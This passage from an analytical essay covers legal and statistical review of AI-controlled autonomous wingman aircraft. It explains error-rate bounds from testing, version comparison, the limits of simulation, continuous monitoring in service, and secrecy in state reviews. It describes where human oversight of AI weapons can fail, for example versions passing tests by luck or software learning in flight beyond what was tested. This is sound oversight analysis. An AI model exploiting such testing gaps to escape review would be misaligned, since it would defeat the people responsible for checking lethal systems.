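highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 tests without an error, the true error rate could still be almost 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the wingman would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. If one of the 300 tests goes wrong, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%. Engineers can't correct the fault and keep the other 299 results, because the corrected software is a new version and may behave differently in those tests.

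| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests for one version | Clean tests for a year of weekly updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 156,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 3.1 million |

The last row is roughly the Patriot's rate of wrong engagements per friendly sortie in 2003. Even at that rate, three people died. No air force could fly the 60,000 tests a week needed to show that its wingmen were even that safe.

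The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble combat. Three hundred approaches by the same two jets over the same range in clear weather provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests in realistic conditions. Buchan adds that developers often can't explain why a neural network gives a particular answer, so good test results may owe more to luck than to sound design. For instance, a classifier might have learned to recognise the test range instead of the friendly aircraft.

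An air force that installs any version that passes its tests is more likely to install a bad one, passed by luck, when engineers submit new versions often. If they submitted 52 weekly versions that all had a 1% error rate, and each faced 300 tests, two or three would pass all of them on average.

Testers can still avoid starting over every week by running 3,000 recorded encounters through the old and new versions and comparing the results. If all the results match, the two versions probably disagree in fewer than 0.1% of similar encounters, so the new version's error rate should be at most 0.1 percentage points higher. This takes computer time instead of flying time, and any disagreement shows engineers which encounters to investigate.

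But if testers compare each version only with the previous one, these small allowances add up. After 52 updates, the error rate could rise by up to 5.2 points without any single comparison revealing a difference. Testers should therefore compare every update with the version that passed the full review. They also can't use recordings to find out what would have happened if the new software had flown the wingman to a different position, where its radar would have picked up something else.

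### Simulation

Simulators can produce millions of such encounters. If wingman B makes no mistakes in 100,000 of them, the formula gives a limit of 0.003%, but that limit applies only to the simulated world. A simulator in which every transponder works would never reproduce the failure that contributed to the loss of the British Tornado.

Air forces validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with real flights. Suppose it correctly predicts the wingman's decision in 30 out of 30 flights. By the same formula, it could still be wrong in up to about 10% of cases, so the 100,000 simulated encounters can't by themselves show that the real error rate is below 10%. The real rate is probably much lower, because most wrong predictions wouldn't involve an attack on a friendly aircraft, but these tests can't show how much lower. Comparing the simulator with 300 real flights would give a tighter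 limit.

Simulation is still very useful for finding faults. If the wingman attacks an airliner in a realistic simulation, engineers learn of the fault without endangering anyone. They can use their few real flights to check the cases that look most dangerous. Simulation is less useful for proving that the software is safe when no faults appear.

### Review after the weapon enters service

Lawand recommends a new review when evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, even after purchase. Belgium's and Norway's published rules also require another review when important information or circumstances change. Australia goes further and plans to keep reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their service, an approach that Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders support. Buchan argues that Article 36 does not require continuous review, because it covers only "new" weapons and a weapon becomes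 new again only after a material change.

The practical difference may be small. An air force could monitor its wingmen continuously and start a legal review only when the results fall outside the approved range. It would also need to stop the software from learning in flight, because the results could otherwise fall outside that range before anyone had tested the changed software. Engineers could instead collect the data, retrain the software on the ground and release it as a new version.

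Wingmen will seldom fire in peacetime, so there will be few real shots to monitor. But testers could run the identification software during ordinary flights with its weapons functions disconnected. Around 30,000 flights cross European airspace on a normal day. If the software correctly classified 30,000 airliners without an error, the formula would put its error rate for similar airliners below 0.01%. Testers could run each new version on the recorded data within hours. These tests would provide strong evidence about airliners but little about damaged friendly fighters, which are much rarer.

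Cyber weapons raise similar questions about when to repeat a legal review, because their users often rewrite them. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests using experience with cyber weapons to decide when a learning system needs another review.

### Secret reviews by the buyer

Critics can object that this system relies on defence ministries to review, usually in secret, weapons they want to buy. Buchan acknowledges that secrecy leads to uneven reviews and to doubts about whether some states conduct them at all. A ministry that has spent billions on a wingman also has a reason to call an update too minor to need a new review.

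Governments can reply that the legal duty falls on the state buying the weapon, and that only that state's experts can see the classified test data. Lawand confirms that states don't have to publish their findings, although she argues that parties to the Protocol must share their procedures with one another.

That reply justifies secrecy about test results, but not about the rules for starting a review. An enemy gains little from knowing that Germany reviews a wingman again whenever its target class changes. Australia has published its guide, and France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures. In April 2024 the Australian Defence Force brought together experts from eight states in Sydney to discuss reviews of autonomous weapons, according to the report summary reposted in *Weapons* on the blog barnoldlaw (2024).

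The reviewers can also be more independent of the buyer. In Sweden, the government appoints the review committee, which includes an international lawyer from the foreign ministry, and its decisions can be appealed. Britain, Italy and Japan could check one another's work on their shared fighter by exchanging secret test results, and still reach their own legal conclusions. If each country also designed some of its own tests, they would be more likely to find a fault than if all three relied on the manufacturer's report.
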